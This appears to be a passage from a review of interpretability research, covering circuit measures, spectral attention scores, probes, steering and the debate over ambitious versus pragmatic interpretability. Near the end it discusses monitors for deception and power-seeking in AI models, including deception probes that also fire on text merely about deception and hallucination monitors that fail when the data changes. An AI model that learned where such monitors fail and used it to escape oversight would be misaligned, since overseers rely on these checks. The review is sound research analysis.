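Carmichael attributes the difference within Pythia to architecture, but eight sizes provide little evidence. The two lowest-scoring sizes have the same numbers of layers and heads, but two of the 28 possible pairs match in this way, so chance alone would produce such a result about 7% of the time. Training clearly matters too, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same numbers of layers and heads but scored 0.313 and 0.093. The larger of the two low-scoring Pythia models scored 0.297 early in training, then lost the signal while its predictions kept improving.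 A probe that works on one model may therefore fail on the next version.

### A circuit measure compared with confidence

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared a circuit measure with probes and confidence. They gave 13 models the same addition and subtraction problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

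For each model, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for problems written in digits. They then measured how much those neurons contributed to the model's answer when the problem was written in words. The calculation compares the model's own answers to a problem and to a version with plus and minus swapped, so it doesn't require the correct answers.

Models tended to rely more on the neurons for digits when they answered correctly. They were almost always wrong when they hardly used these neurons, but heavy use predicted a correct answer less reliably.

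For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues combined the circuit measure with two probes and two confidence measures. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness they attributed to the circuit measure and to output entropy, the strongest of the other four.

| Problems in | Circuit measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

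The circuit measure remained statistically significant in all three languages when the other measures were included, so it isn't just another measure of confidence. This is good evidence that a circuit can add information, although entropy is easier to compute and did at least as well. The circuit measure also matched or beat both probes, but the researchers had trained those probes only on problems written in digits. Few questions outside arithmetic have a counterpart as convenient as the same problem with the signs swapped.

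### Attention as a graph

Spectral measures use neither circuits nor trained probes. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, treats the attention in each layer as a graph with tokens as its nodes. If A is the table of how much each token attends to each other token, the strengths of the connections are

**W = (A + Aᵀ) / 2**

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and the result is averaged over the heads. Each token's activations are values on its node. The method splits these values into patterns, from smooth ones, in which strongly connected tokens have similar values, to rough ones, in which they differ. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each token's total connection strength. The main score, the high-frequency energy ratio, is the share of the squared values that belongs to the rougher half of the patterns.

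With two tokens, the smooth pattern gives both the same value and the rough one gives them opposite values. Values of 3 and 1 have a smooth part of 2 and a rough part of 1, since 3 = 2 + 1 and 1 = 2 − 1. The squares of these parts are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. For values of 3 and −1, the smooth part is 1 and the rough part is 2, so the ratio is 0.8.

Noël had seven models read 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. Valid proofs tended to have lower ratios. With the best score and layer for each model, a single threshold classified 85.9 to 95.6% of the proofs correctly. When Noël chose the threshold on some proofs and tested it on others, accuracy was 73.6 to 83.5%. Always guessing "invalid" would have been right about 57% of the time.

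These results are hard to interpret because people had written all 154 proofs originally labelled valid and models had written all 300 labelled invalid. The score could partly reflect whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Noël tested this by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas in 40 human proofs. In the smallest Llama model, these changes raised the ratio by 1.1 standard deviations, whereas the largest gap in the main comparison for that model was 3.0.

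Noël also inspected proofs that the score classified as valid but Lean had rejected. Noël often concluded that Lean had rejected them for a technical reason, such as a timeout, and relabelled those proofs as valid. This changed 39 labels for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the original labels, those 39 proofs would count as mistakes and lower the reported accuracy of 94.1% by almost nine points. Always guessing "invalid" would be right 66% of the time under those labels. Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs across the models, and in 13.7% of them, the model had written that its proof was incomplete.

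Choosing proofs by this ratio worked better than choosing them by the model's confidence. When Llama-3.1-8B made 16 attempts at each problem, the attempt with the best ratio was correct 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the attempt with the highest probability and 37.1% when the two measures were combined. On ordinary written solutions to maths problems, however, the smallest Llama model's spectral threshold was 77.1% accurate, barely above the 76.6% from always guessing the more common label.

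Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses which token attends to which but leaves W unchanged. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove that any score that depends only on the symmetric part of their rescaled attention matrix, or only on its singular values, is unchanged when the direction of attention is reversed. They apply the theorem to features of three published hallucination detectors. They don't discuss Noël's method in that argument, but its graph has the same limitation by construction. The limitation may matter little in GPT-style models, because their tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the fully reversed pattern never occurs.

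Dahlem and colleagues measured conductance, which is low when attention forms a bottleneck and high when it spreads widely. Hallucinations were associated with low conductance on one set of questions and with high conductance on a set of medical questions. A monitor calibrated on the first set would therefore tend to flag the wrong answers on the second. They also found that controlling for text length lowered some AUROCs by as much as 0.28, so evaluations need to account for length as well as confidence.

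### Detecting an error and correcting it

Even a score that detects errors may not help to correct them. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

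Basu and colleagues call this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model represents and what it does, but an AUROC and a detection rate are different quantities. Their choice of cases also helps the probe. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

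They then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing a model's activations. One used Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through labelled medical concepts, and the other three used Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
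| Raising sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching one layer towards detected cases | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a "detected hazard" direction, strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Adding the direction worked best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five missed hazards, while a random direction corrected seven.

These results are evidence against steering a model with an average difference between right and wrong cases. They are weaker evidence against repairing a mechanism that researchers understand, because none of the interventions began by tracing why the model had missed a particular hazard. The sparse autoencoder was also a weak example, because an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. A good detector can be useful without steering, since a hospital could send flagged cases to a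 doctor.

### What interpretability is for

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about what to work on, because they want different things from interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an ambitious programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for "a checkup that has a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues" (quoted in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei Warns of the Danger of Black Box AI*, 2025), including deception, power-seeking and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use the results alongside training, much as a doctor uses a scan to diagnose a disease before prescribing treatment.

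Doctors trust a scan because someone has measured how often it misses a disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Amodei's check-up would need the same two error rates, measured on models whose faults researchers already know.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think mechanistic interpretability will probably fail to provide such a check-up. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. They argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand must leave almost everything out, and that "[c]ompression means losing edge cases, which are essential for performance and safety".

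Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier interpretability results. Some maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a model barely changed when researchers randomised the model's layers. Google DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the components it found worked less well after a slight change in the question's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead with representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns.

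The argument about edge cases fits the evidence on IOI, where the hand-made circuit matched almost all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its wrong ones. But the argument is strongest against explanations of the whole model. A single behaviour can have a short explanation even if the model is complex, and researchers have found induction heads in many models. Basu and colleagues' experiments show that patterns across many neurons aren't automatically better either.

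Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes a position between these two. The company's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and it measures progress on practical test tasks. The team recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. It advises researchers to "design new methods only once baselines have failed", according to the Google DeepMind summary. Neel Nanda, who described the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to a summary by the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

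This approach would have exposed many of the weaknesses described above, because it requires comparison with a simpler method. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that demanding a practical benefit in advance may rule out the most important work, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* acknowledges the approach's appeal but calls it "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric.

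Other defenders of mechanistic analysis want to use it to repair failures, much as engineers debug software. An engineer can't prove that a browser will never crash, but can find the faulty routine, fix it and check that the fix breaks nothing else within a defined range of inputs. Leo Gao, who defends the ambitious programme, bets that deeper understanding will also carry over better when models change.

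A probe can't replace circuit analysis, because it may show that an answer is probably wrong without showing what to change. The known-entity account of made-up answers and the arithmetic repairs both identified something to change. Defenders of circuit analysis still need to show that such repairs work on errors nobody selected in advance, and that they fix more errors and cause fewer new ones than a simple steering vector or a random change of the same size.

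### What developers use

Developers' practice so far looks closer to the pragmatic position. None of the simple methods that Google DeepMind recommends requires finding a circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the company gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results, which included performing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Activation probes have come closest to routine use. Carmichael cites Kramár and colleagues (2026), who built probes intended for production and found that they can fail when the kind of input changes. He also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose probes for strategic deception had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 but sometimes responded to text that was merely about deception.

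These probes check for particular dangers, such as a harmful request or a deceptive answer. Even if they detected every harmful request, they wouldn't measure how often the model gets medical questions wrong, and neither does circuit tracing.
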